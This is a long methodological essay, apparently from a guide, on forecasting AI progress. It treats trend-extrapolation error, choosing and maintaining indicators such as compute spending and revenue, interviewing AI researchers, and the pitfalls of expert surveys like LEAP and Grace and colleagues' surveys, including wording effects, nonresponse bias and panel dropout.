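Epoch AI's test covered forecasts mainly six months ahead and never more than twelve. Evidence on longer horizons comes from other technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used the earlier costs of 62 technologies to forecast their later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Simple exponential trends predicted almost as well as the best rule tested, and errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon.

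Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, derived a formula for this growth and checked it on 53 technologies. In its simplest form, for a forecast *τ* years ahead based on *m* years of data, the expected squared error is proportional to:

*τ* + *τ*² / *m*

The first term comes from random shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, which matters more the further ahead the forecast extends. With five years of data, the typical error five years ahead is 2.9 times the error one year ahead, and ten years ahead it is five times as large. These errors are on a logarithmic scale, so if a one-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, a five-year forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3, and a ten-year forecast by more than 7.

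Forecasts of AI will probably do worse than this. The formula assumes that the underlying rate stays the same, but the arrival of reasoning models changed it. One group measured how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. From data up to April 2026, the group expected this length to exceed seven minutes by 2028. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. For AI capabilities, a trend line seems a reasonable baseline for a year or two. Beyond that, a team should show a wide range and ask experts what might change the trend.

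### Investment, revenue, talent and adoption

Gruetzemacher treats social indicators as the societal equivalent of a technology's functional capacity, so much the same criteria apply to both. A good social indicator measures what the forecast is about and has enough historical data. It also keeps the same definition over time, which matters because changing definitions cause most of the problems.

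A common source for AI investment is Our World in Data's series on private investment, which stood at $130 billion for 2024. LEAP's median expert expected $260 billion by 2030. Murphy and colleagues note that the series covers only certain private deals. It may leave out publicly traded companies, companies' own research budgets, government money, data centres and chip manufacturing. In 2026, Epoch AI put worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. The years differ, but most of the gap between this and the $130 billion probably comes from what each figure counts. An expert who thinks of AI investment as spending on data centres will forecast a figure far too high for the private series.

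Individual companies' compute spending is a narrower and clearer indicator. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

Revenue is evidence that customers find AI worth paying for, and it is the number meant in the title of Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). The usual figure is *annualised* revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. In September 2026 many outlets gave OpenAI's as $70 billion. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), that it was closer to $50 billion. The higher figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Either method can be defended,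 but a forecaster who uses different methods for two companies will get the comparison wrong, and one who changes method between two dates will see growth or decline that never happened.

*Talent.* A headcount of AI researchers depends on who counts as one, and comparable figures over many years are hard to find. The headcount may also be becoming less informative as agents take over part of the work. OpenAI now tracks how much its staff use agents relative to the cost of human labour, and some researchers there use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents. A small team can leave talent out unless a forecasting target is about hiring or education.

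Surveys of AI adoption may count people who have ever used AI, people who use it every day, or the share of working hours in which people use it. These measures can change at different rates. Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled, which could happen with hardly any new users if existing users turn to AI more often. The team should pick the measure that matches the forecasting target and keep to it.

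Technical series have the same problem. The world's total stock of AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The capacity added each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024 (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). The capacity available for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw number of operations grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

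### Two cases of poor baseline data

In 2025 LEAP asked its experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The organisers gave them a baseline of 2% for November 2024, taken from a draft economics paper. A later draft gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. The median forecast was 18%, nine times the baseline the experts saw but only about four times the revised one.

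How much this distorted the forecasts depends on how the experts reasoned. Those who directly estimated what share of work AI could plausibly assist by 2030 would have said 18% whichever baseline they saw, while those who multiplied the baseline by nine would have said 37% if shown 4.1%. We can't tell from the answers which method they used. The organisers made the easy mistake of showing a very uncertain number as a single value, though the 2% figure was not clearly wrong, since it lies inside the later range.

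The second case comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months. Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared their forecasts with the inputs to Epoch AI's 2023 model.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60m (2023) | $35m (2024) | $60m (2024) |
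| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6–4.5× | 1.2–1.6× | 1.4–1.7× |

The experts and the superforecasters both gave much lower spending growth than Epoch AI, but only the superforecasters gave a lower level of spending. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Of the inputs, spending growth made the most difference to the date.

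Old data explain part of this. The question on efficiency relied on a table of image-recognition results with only a few entries, last updated in May 2019. One team took the lack of new entries as a possible sign that researchers had lost interest, and the lowest forecasts in another team came from a member who allowed for long periods without improvement. These forecasters were treating a gap in the record as evidence about the technology. On spending, some teams thought that the cost of the largest runs had stayed near $10 million for several years. Epoch AI's research came out after the tournament closed.

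The comparison isn't entirely fair to the participants, though. Their growth rates are averages up to 2050, and growth at the top of Epoch AI's range couldn't last that long. Spending that started at $60 million and grew by 91% a year would exceed world economic output well before then. Hadshar also attributes part of the disagreement to differences in question wording.

### An indicator sheet for a small team

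No single series passes all the tests, so Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing several imperfect ones. A small team can keep seven on a single page:

| Indicator | Latest figure | Source | Note for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | Up 5× a year since 2020 | Epoch AI | Measures effort; recent runs may be missing |
| Combined benchmark index | 174 (Nov 2026) | Epoch AI | Points are not equal steps; add the score for the relevant field |
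| Task length at 50% success | About a working week, doubling every 3.6 months (Nov 2026) | Kinniment and colleagues | Mainly software tasks; most human times are estimates |
| Success on real research tasks of 2–4 hours | 46% (Nov 2026) | OpenAI | One company's tasks |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | Nearly $10bn (third quarter of 2026) | Epoch AI | One company; growing about 4× a year |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | About $50bn (autumn 2026) | Axios | Does not count partner sales in full |
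| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 1.6–6.6% (Nov 2024) | Murphy and colleagues | Two years old; show the range |

The team should add one unsaturated benchmark close to its forecasting target and drop any row irrelevant to that target. For each series with enough history, a small log-scale chart can show the long-run and recent trends together, with the date each implies.

Each figure should appear with its date, definition and uncertainty. When a source changes its method, as METR did in January 2026, the team should keep the old series and start a new one next to it, because joining them would create a jump unrelated to AI progress. Updating the figures every quarter and checking them in the week before any survey goes out is probably enough. The team should save the exact sheet each panel saw. If a baseline later proves wrong, as LEAP's may have been, the team will know which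 forecasts it could have affected and can ask those experts again.

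## What do interviews with experts add?

Interviews can show why experts who look at the same trend line expect different things, which a questionnaire that asks only for a date can't. Researchers in an earlier survey had given dates for the automation of AI research and development (R&D) that ranged from years to centuries away, so Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. They mostly agreed on which problems were hard and disagreed about when AI would solve them. But the two most pessimistic also doubted that an AI agent able to run experiments and fix bugs would speed up research much. If they had given only dates, this doubt would have looked like a disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

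Interviews can also explain an odd result. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average they saved time with Claude, the company's AI, but some spent much longer on tasks when they used it. Some of this group had to clean up Claude's code, while others were persisting with work they would once have abandoned. The survey answers didn't distinguish between these two reasons, though the first is a drawback of using AI and the second may be a benefit.

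Experts know things that never appear in the papers and patents that technology mining covers. One of Owen's participants spent much of their time on problems in large computing clusters, which research papers rarely describe. The same person noticed that none of Owen's sample tests for AI agents covered building datasets, although researchers put a lot of effort into it. A forecaster who hears this early can add dataset building to the list of things to forecast.

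Experts can also point out ambiguous wording in questions. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), one researcher objected that "deciding what experiments to run" could mean several things. Anthropic's survey of its staff had a similar problem. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude, but some may have counted only work that needs no checking, while others included work that needs a light check. Interviewing a few people first can help a team fix such phrases before it sends out the survey.

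### A protocol for a one-hour interview

Gruetzemacher advises forecasters to list the perspectives they need before choosing experts. For a forecast about automating AI research, the list might include someone who trains large models, someone who runs computing clusters and an academic who doubts that AI research can be automated. The best-informed people should cover the most important perspectives, and published material can cover the rest.

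The team will need to invite far more people than it hopes to interview. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25. At that rate, the team would need to send nearly 90 invitations to get 12 interviews.

A few days before the call, the interviewer sends each expert the exact wording of the target and an indicator sheet with only the rows relevant to it. Everyone should get the same sheet. Otherwise, two experts may disagree only because they saw different data.

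The expert writes down a probability or a date at the start of the call, before any discussion. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe how the OECD collected experts' judgements of AI, list several group methods in which experts estimate alone, discuss, and then estimate again. In a one-to-one interview, the first estimate records what the expert thought before the interviewer could influence it. The interviewer should ask for the second estimate before the call ends. When the OECD invited experts to revise their survey ratings after a meeting, none did, though many had described during the meeting how their judgement had changed.

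The middle of the interview is for asking about the expert's reasons, and it helps to start with something the expert has done. Forethought asked each researcher to pick a real project that had lasted at least a month, estimate how much faster it would have gone with abundant AI labour, and say what would have stopped it going faster still. The interviewers asked about the overall pace of AI progress only after that.

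When an expert made a prediction, Field and colleagues often asked "what evidence or observations would change your mind?", and milestones or evidence of this kind came up in 22 of their 25 transcripts. This is probably the most valuable question for a forecaster to ask in an hour-long interview, because the answers could become new forecasting targets.

Afterwards the team *codes* the transcripts, attaching short labels such as "compute is the limit" to passages to compare them. Field wrote the labels alone, and the AI model Claude then sorted participants' positions on the main questions, one transcript at a time. Nobody measured whether a second person would have chosen the same labels. This seems to matter, because two of the reported counts differ. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to keep AI systems with advanced research abilities increasingly for internal use.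 In the results, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected this. The two counts probably follow different rules. A team should write down its counting rule and have a second person code a few transcripts.

### When new themes stop appearing

Researchers often stop interviewing at *saturation*, the point at which further interviews add no new themes. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, tracked this through 60 interviews with female sex workers in Ghana and Nigeria. The first six interviews produced 80 codes, the next six added 20, and the six after that added five. The first twelve interviews yielded 92% of the codes found in all 30 Ghanaian interviews. Of the 36 most common codes, 34 appeared within the first six interviews.

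Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles on saturation and found that studies based on real interviews reached it after 9 to 17 interviews. Most of these studies had a narrow aim and interviewed similar people. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, suggest nine interviews to notice themes and 24 to understand what they mean to people.

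A little arithmetic shows what 12 interviews can miss. If a share *p* of experts would mention a certain reason, the chance that *n* randomly chosen experts all fail to mention it is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Twelve interviews have about a 3% chance of missing a reason that a quarter of experts would give, and a 28% chance of missing one that a tenth would give. In simulations by van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, the number of interviews needed also depended more on how likely each theme was to come up than on how many themes there were. Choosing interviewees who were likely to add something new was much more efficient than choosing them at random.

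AI researchers are also a more mixed group than the people interviewed in most of these studies. Guest and colleagues suggest about 12 interviews per group when the aim is to compare groups, which would mean 24 for company and academic researchers. Field and colleagues interviewed seven people working at leading AI companies and nine academics. A small team could analyse ten interviews, then stop once three more in a row add nothing new, a rule that *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* attributes to Francis and colleagues. The number of interviews this takes still depends on how finely the team divides its themes.

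Saturation, the point at which further interviews add no new reasons, doesn't show that a probability is accurate. Suppose 12 experts give a target a 20% chance and the last three add no new reasons. The team has probably heard the common arguments, but all 12 experts may rely on the same outdated test result. A thirteenth expert who also relies on it will make the forecast look more secure without improving it.

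Twelve interviews are too few to measure how common a view is. If eight of 12 randomly chosen researchers expect something, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all researchers who expect it runs from about 35% to 90%. It is also hard to know what interviewees think about a topic they don't raise. Eleven of Field's 25 participants brought up computing power as a limit on automated research, but the other 14 may not have thought to mention it.

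### What AI researchers have told interviewers

Field and colleagues interviewed experts in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research, and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster pace. Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles.

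One company researcher forecast that AI would be able to complete a 40-hour task in spring 2027, assuming that this was about five doublings away and that the length of task AI can complete would double every four months. METR's estimates reached about 40 hours in November 2026, roughly half a year earlier. METR changed its set of tasks between the forecast and that estimate, so part of the difference may come from the measurement.

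Owen's interviews are older, and their predictions covered five years, to about 2029. The two most optimistic participants expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions by then. Most of the others expected better assistants that would fully automate few tasks. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). One of Owen's pessimists called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit for AI assistance. Anthropic's staff reported an average gain of 50% in August 2025, though people tend to overestimate such gains.

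All eight of Owen's participants agreed that automation would centre on coding and debugging, and that forming hypotheses and interpreting results would be harder. The coding figures support them, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI sometimes predicts better than human experts which research ideas will succeed, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. AI may therefore take over research tasks in a less clear order than the participants expected.

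In Forethought's interviews from March 2024, experts mostly agreed on what would limit AI progress but not on how fast it would be. Five current or former researchers at leading AI companies were asked to imagine that each employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives 900 times as much mental work. Most thought that the time and computing power needed to run experiments would hold progress back. Small experiments would speed up most, because writing the code is usually most of the work. Estimates of how much faster AI would advance ranged from 2 to 20 times. A forecaster can use this bottleneck to choose what to track, such as the computing power available for experiments, but shouldn't take the middle of that range as a forecast.

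None of these studies compared forecasts made with and without interviews. The case for calling interviews essential therefore rests on two plausible but untested benefits, better questions and a fuller list of reasons.

### Influence, selection, secrecy and money

An interviewer can lead an expert towards an answer. Field and colleagues asked whether participants could imagine AI research "feeding back on itself in a positive feedback loop", which suggests the idea to someone who might not have raised it. Baret and colleagues want facilitators to keep their own views out of the discussion, and a fixed script helps with this. Because experts make their first estimate privately before the conversation, the interviewer can't influence that number, but can still influence the reasons they give afterwards.

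An AI interviewer could make the questions more uniform, and Anthropic has used one to interview 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists. But *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports that some of the summaries participants submitted were incomplete, unusable or inconsistent with the protocol, and it did not test whether the interviews were as rich as human-led ones. A human interviewer is still safer for a study with only a dozen hard-to-find experts.

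Recruiting experts through personal networks distorts the sample. Forethought found its five researchers through existing contacts and considered them most representative of people who expect fairly quick progress. Field and colleagues recruited ten of their 25 participants through contacts and recommendations, and seven by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion". Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but this doesn't show what AI researchers in general think. One participant doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. Field and colleagues tried to correct for the distortion by asking participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. This works well for collecting reasons but does little to make percentages more representative, so a team should get those from a survey with a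 better sample.

Company researchers may know the most but be the least free to talk. It helps to offer them anonymity and the right to skip questions and check quotations, as Field and colleagues did. They also interviewed four people who had left leading companies. Such people may speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly. An interviewer can ask a current employee which public measure they trust most, since answering reveals no secret. None of this removes the limits set by a confidentiality agreement, and the problem will grow if companies keep more of their best models private.

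Financial incentives are a harder problem. Some of Field's participants said that companies which depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. In Anthropic's study, both the interviewer and the interviewees had this incentive, because the company was asking its own staff about its own product. Academics have incentives too. A PhD student told Field that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being mocked as crackpots, and a company researcher thought that fear of losing funding kept academics from discussing it. Recording each expert's affiliation and comparing the groups will show whether their answers differ, but not why, because the people with the most to gain have also seen the newest systems. The best response is to ask for claims that others can check, and to give less weight to claims they can't.

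### From an answer to a survey question

Interviews can produce questions that could serve as forecasting targets, as the Delphi study in Gruetzemacher's dissertation did. One of Field's participants, a researcher at a nonprofit, said that a meaningful sign of progress would be an AI system that trained a "7B model" (one with seven billion parameters) on its own. The system could have careful prompting and a little human help, and it wouldn't have to succeed reliably.

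Experts could read this in several ways. "Train" might mean building a model from nothing or adjusting an existing one, and "a little help" might mean one message or fifty. The answer also gives no deadline and no standard for the finished model. A checkable version could read:

> By 31 December 2028, will an AI developer or independent evaluator publish a report, with logs, of an AI agent training a language model of at least seven billion parameters from random starting values? People may write the first prompt but may not help after that. The model must score at least 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, without having trained on the test's questions. One run that meets these conditions is enough.

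With this wording, the answer is still no if a company does this in secret, so the question measures public demonstrations. Another of Field's participants pointed out that thresholds generally move further from what people worry about as they become more concrete.

The team should therefore send the draft question back to the expert and ask for two more numbers: the chance that AI will do most AI research by 2032 if the answer to it turns out to be yes, and the chance if the answer is no. If the expert says 60% and 20%, the question is worth including in the survey. If both numbers are 40%, the rewording has lost what made the expert's original answer interesting.

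The last check is whether the event has already happened. Several of Field's participants suggested watching for AI that could complete 40-hour tasks, but AI has since reached that milestone, so a survey today could no longer use it as a forecasting question.

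## How far can surveys of AI experts be trusted?

A survey lets a team question far more experts than it could interview, and the numerical answers are easy to average and quote. But the answers depend on who chose to reply and on small differences in how the questions were worded, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell how much these factors affected it.

### Three designs

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the largest of the three surveys compared here. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. They reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). They offered everyone $50 because the offer had substantially raised the response rate in a pilot. To keep the survey short, they gave each person a random selection of the questions.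 Each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, received date estimates from about 250 people, and 1,714 people estimated when machines would outperform people at every task.

For *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019), Gruetzemacher and two colleagues approached randomly chosen attendees in person at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, a rate of 40%. That rate excludes everyone who refused on the spot, so it overstates the share of people approached who answered. The main questions were how many years it would take before AI could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid to do.

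To find out who was good at forecasting, they also asked four *calibration questions* about events that might happen within three years, such as the arrival of highly autonomous cars. Some outcomes were still unknown when they analysed the answers, so they used a cruder check and looked for answers of exactly 0% or 100%, which nobody could justify without inside information. Of the 157 experts, 41 gave at least one such answer. Taking this into account had no clear effect on the results, and they called the test inconclusive.

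Four questions are too few to measure calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of four independent events whose true probability is 50%. There is a 31% chance that at least three will happen, making her look well calibrated. A few such questions can show which experts don't use probabilities sensibly, but they can't rank the others.

LEAP's organisers send the same panel of experts five or six questions about once a month, with background data and rules for settling each question. They pay each expert about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy. Depending on the question, experts give a probability, a single number or three *quantiles*, the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Some of these forecasts can already be checked, including one for a coding benchmark that AI overtook soon after the survey closed (Forecasting Research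 Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

| | Grace and colleagues | Gruetzemacher | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | Summer 2018 | Monthly since June 2025 |
| Sample | 2,778 authors of AI papers | 164 conference attendees | 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy |
| Recruitment | Email to all authors with a known address | Random approach in person, then email | Invitations to selected experts, plus recommendations |
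| Response rate | 15% | 40% of those who gave an address | About 7% of the candidate list |
| Main format | Three pairs of years and probabilities | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Probabilities, quantiles and single numbers |

### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked about the end point of automation in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" meant that machines could do the same for every *occupation*. In both cases, they told respondents to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and full automation of labour should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

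The respondents put it much later. These are the years in which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance:

| Survey year | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) gives the 2016 figure for occupations as 122 years from the survey.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a very hard case will probably give a later date. People may also imagine physical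 work when they read "occupation", or think about adoption despite being told not to.

Either way, the survey supports a much weaker claim than "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047." A government that read only the answers to the other question would think it had almost 70 more years.

### A date or a probability

The organisers of the 2023 survey asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (*fixed-probability* questions). They asked the other half for the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and, for most questions, 50 years (*fixed-year* questions). They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

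Experts' forecasts depend on how the question is asked. The survey asked one group in how many years machines that can do every task would reach a given probability, and asked another group how probable such machines were by a given year. The first group reached a 50% chance after 17 years (2040) and the second after 34 (2057), though people with consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both questions. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two formats equal weight, because nobody knows which is more accurate.

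The list of years may itself influence respondents. If a question offers 10, 20 and 40 years, they may infer that 40 years is a reasonable time to wait and spread their probabilities over the whole period. This explanation is a guess, but the direction of the effect is well established, since the 2016 and 2022 surveys found it too.

A team that changes formats between two surveys could therefore see a 17-year shift even if nobody had changed their mind. The actual shift from 2022 to 2023 was 13 years. We can be fairly confident that opinion did move, because even the fixed-year group's forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Changes between identical surveys are generally more trustworthy than the dates, because much of the effect of the wording should cancel out. They still aren't fully reliable. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI doing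 every task hardly changed, while the date for AI doing every occupation became 26 years later.

Wording matters even more for very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events.

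Some people also misread questions or answer carelessly. In the 2023 survey, 196 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is inconsistent because an event can't be less likely to have happened by 2043 than by 2033. The organisers removed those answers. Others typed a calendar year such as 2033 where the question asked for a number of years. Errors like these are easy to spot, but if someone misunderstands a question and gives a plausible answer, the mistake can't be detected from the answer alone.

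### What did 23% mean?

LEAP's organisers wrote detailed rules for settling their questions, but one question still caused a dispute. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. They then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23% of panelists, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

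titotal, who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that this mixed up three different quantities:

- the chance that progress will be rapid;
- the chance that the panel will most commonly choose "rapid";
- the share of panelists who will choose "rapid".

The report gave the first, a footnote described the second, and the survey had asked for the third.

In titotal's example, an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks that if progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that the panel will say so, and if it isn't, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will call it rapid. Her chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

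0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

An expert with a belief of 23% should therefore answer 36%. The same arithmetic works for the share of panelists, if she expects 90% of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. More troublingly, an expert who makes those assumptions and answers 23% believes that the chance of rapid progress is only about 4%.

A predicted share also doesn't show how sure an expert is. One expert may be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another may see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, because LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards experts for giving the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

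Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what panelists were being asked. One respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misread it. Some panelists, though nobody can tell how many, probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the original report would have described their answers correctly by accident.

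The panel's team asked for forecasts of the panel's vote because people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, which would make forecasts of the scenario itself impossible to score. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also argued that asking about other experts separates a stubborn person's own view from what the panel as a whole will think. He added that this error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which was supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the other findings stood, but replied that one number can't show whether an expert doubts rapid progress or doubts the panel.

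The team corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. titotal suggested first asking experts for their own probability, then adding scorable questions about the panel. This seems the best solution, and it takes only a minute or two of each expert's time.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. A respondent who expects less than that still has to choose "slow" as the closest match, and may raise her other forecasts because the organisers seem to treat such robots as the minimum.

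Later waves word their questions more carefully, but the results are still easy to misread. In spring 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median answers as 80% and 2050, under a heading that experts expect AGI by 2050. But multiplying the 80% chance that it happens by the 50% chance that, if it does, it happens by 2050 gives only a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' other answers give a 75% chance that it happens before 2065 if it happens at all, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Both results are approximate, because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

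The next wave asked experts what would happen in each scenario, which avoided part of the problem. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute reports that the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Experts can answer this without giving a probability for either scenario, but only the forecasts for the scenario that comes true can be scored.

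### The people who don't answer

A large sample doesn't protect a survey from *nonresponse bias*, which arises when the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Suppose 15% of a population responds, and 60% of them expect some event by 2030. If only 40% of the others expect it, the share for the whole population is 43%. More responses from the same kind of people would make the 60% look more precise without bringing it closer to 43%.

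Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague so that people wouldn't take part because of strong views on the subject. They also looked for response bias and found none large enough to matter much, but they could check only characteristics they had data on. Their 2016 survey had a somewhat higher response rate, 21%, but Murphy and colleagues report that its respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than the people who didn't answer, and that both traits were associated with earlier predicted dates for human-level AI.

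LEAP requires much more of experts than a single survey does, and fewer agree to take part. Of the 4,013 candidates on the organisers' full list, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey. The rate was about 11% for policy specialists but only 3.5% for people in industry, who have the closest view of the newest systems. Most of the panel's other 59 experts probably joined on a colleague's recommendation.

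The organisers corrected for some of these differences by *reweighting*, or counting answers from underrepresented groups more and those from overrepresented groups less, but this hardly changed the results. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of the target population but 8% of respondents, so each of their answers counted a little more than twice. People linked to effective altruism, a movement that includes many who worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the target population but 28% of respondents, so each of their answers counted about half.

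This shows that the results don't depend much on the mix of these groups, but it doesn't show whether the lab employees who joined think like their colleagues who declined. Fewer than 30 lab employees represent nearly a fifth of the target population, and they may have more spare time or less confidential information to protect than those who declined.

### Who counts as an expert?

Whom a survey invites can matter as much as who replies. A survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013 gave a median date of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence, and people often cited this as the view of AI experts. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents were leading AI experts. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI.

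Walsh's two groups of AI and robotics researchers gave medians of 2065 and 2061, while a group of non-experts, the readers of an article about a poker-playing AI, gave 2039. Gruetzemacher's survey found the same split among researchers. Those at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at two general conferences, by roughly half for the most advanced systems, and were more certain. The researchers at the human-level AI conference may know more about the subject, or they may have gone because they already expected AGI soon. The survey results don't show which.

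Professional background seems to matter less. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a significant difference, and chance would produce about 5%. With 68 to 119 people in each group, the tests could have missed moderate differences. But the result suggests that a small team should worry less about balancing professions than about the risk of drawing all its experts from a community that already agrees on AGI.

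A team could also define expertise by forecasting skill. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents know AI but have no unusual skill at forecasting in general. They recommend using researchers' answers alongside other evidence, such as hardware trends and the views of skilled forecasters.

### When experts drop out

A panel can show whether individuals have changed their minds, which a series of one-off surveys can't. In 2026, LEAP repeated one of its first questions, which asked how important AI will be by 2040 compared with earlier technologies. The 10-point scale puts electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at the top. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose by only 0.2 points. But an average can mislead because rises and falls offset each other. Across experts, superforecasters and the public, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a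 point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

This works only for people who keep taking part. The number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. A total of 399 experts and superforecasters completed at least one of the first three waves, and 264 answered both the first and the eighth.

Dropout alone can create a trend in a repeated survey. Suppose half of a 100-person panel expects an event in 2035 and the other half expects it in 2055, so the average is 2045. If 20 people from the 2055 group leave, the average falls to 2042.5 although nobody has changed their forecast. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, where people skip rounds and come back after long gaps. The usual ways of combining the forecasts can then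 produce jumps unrelated to the economy.

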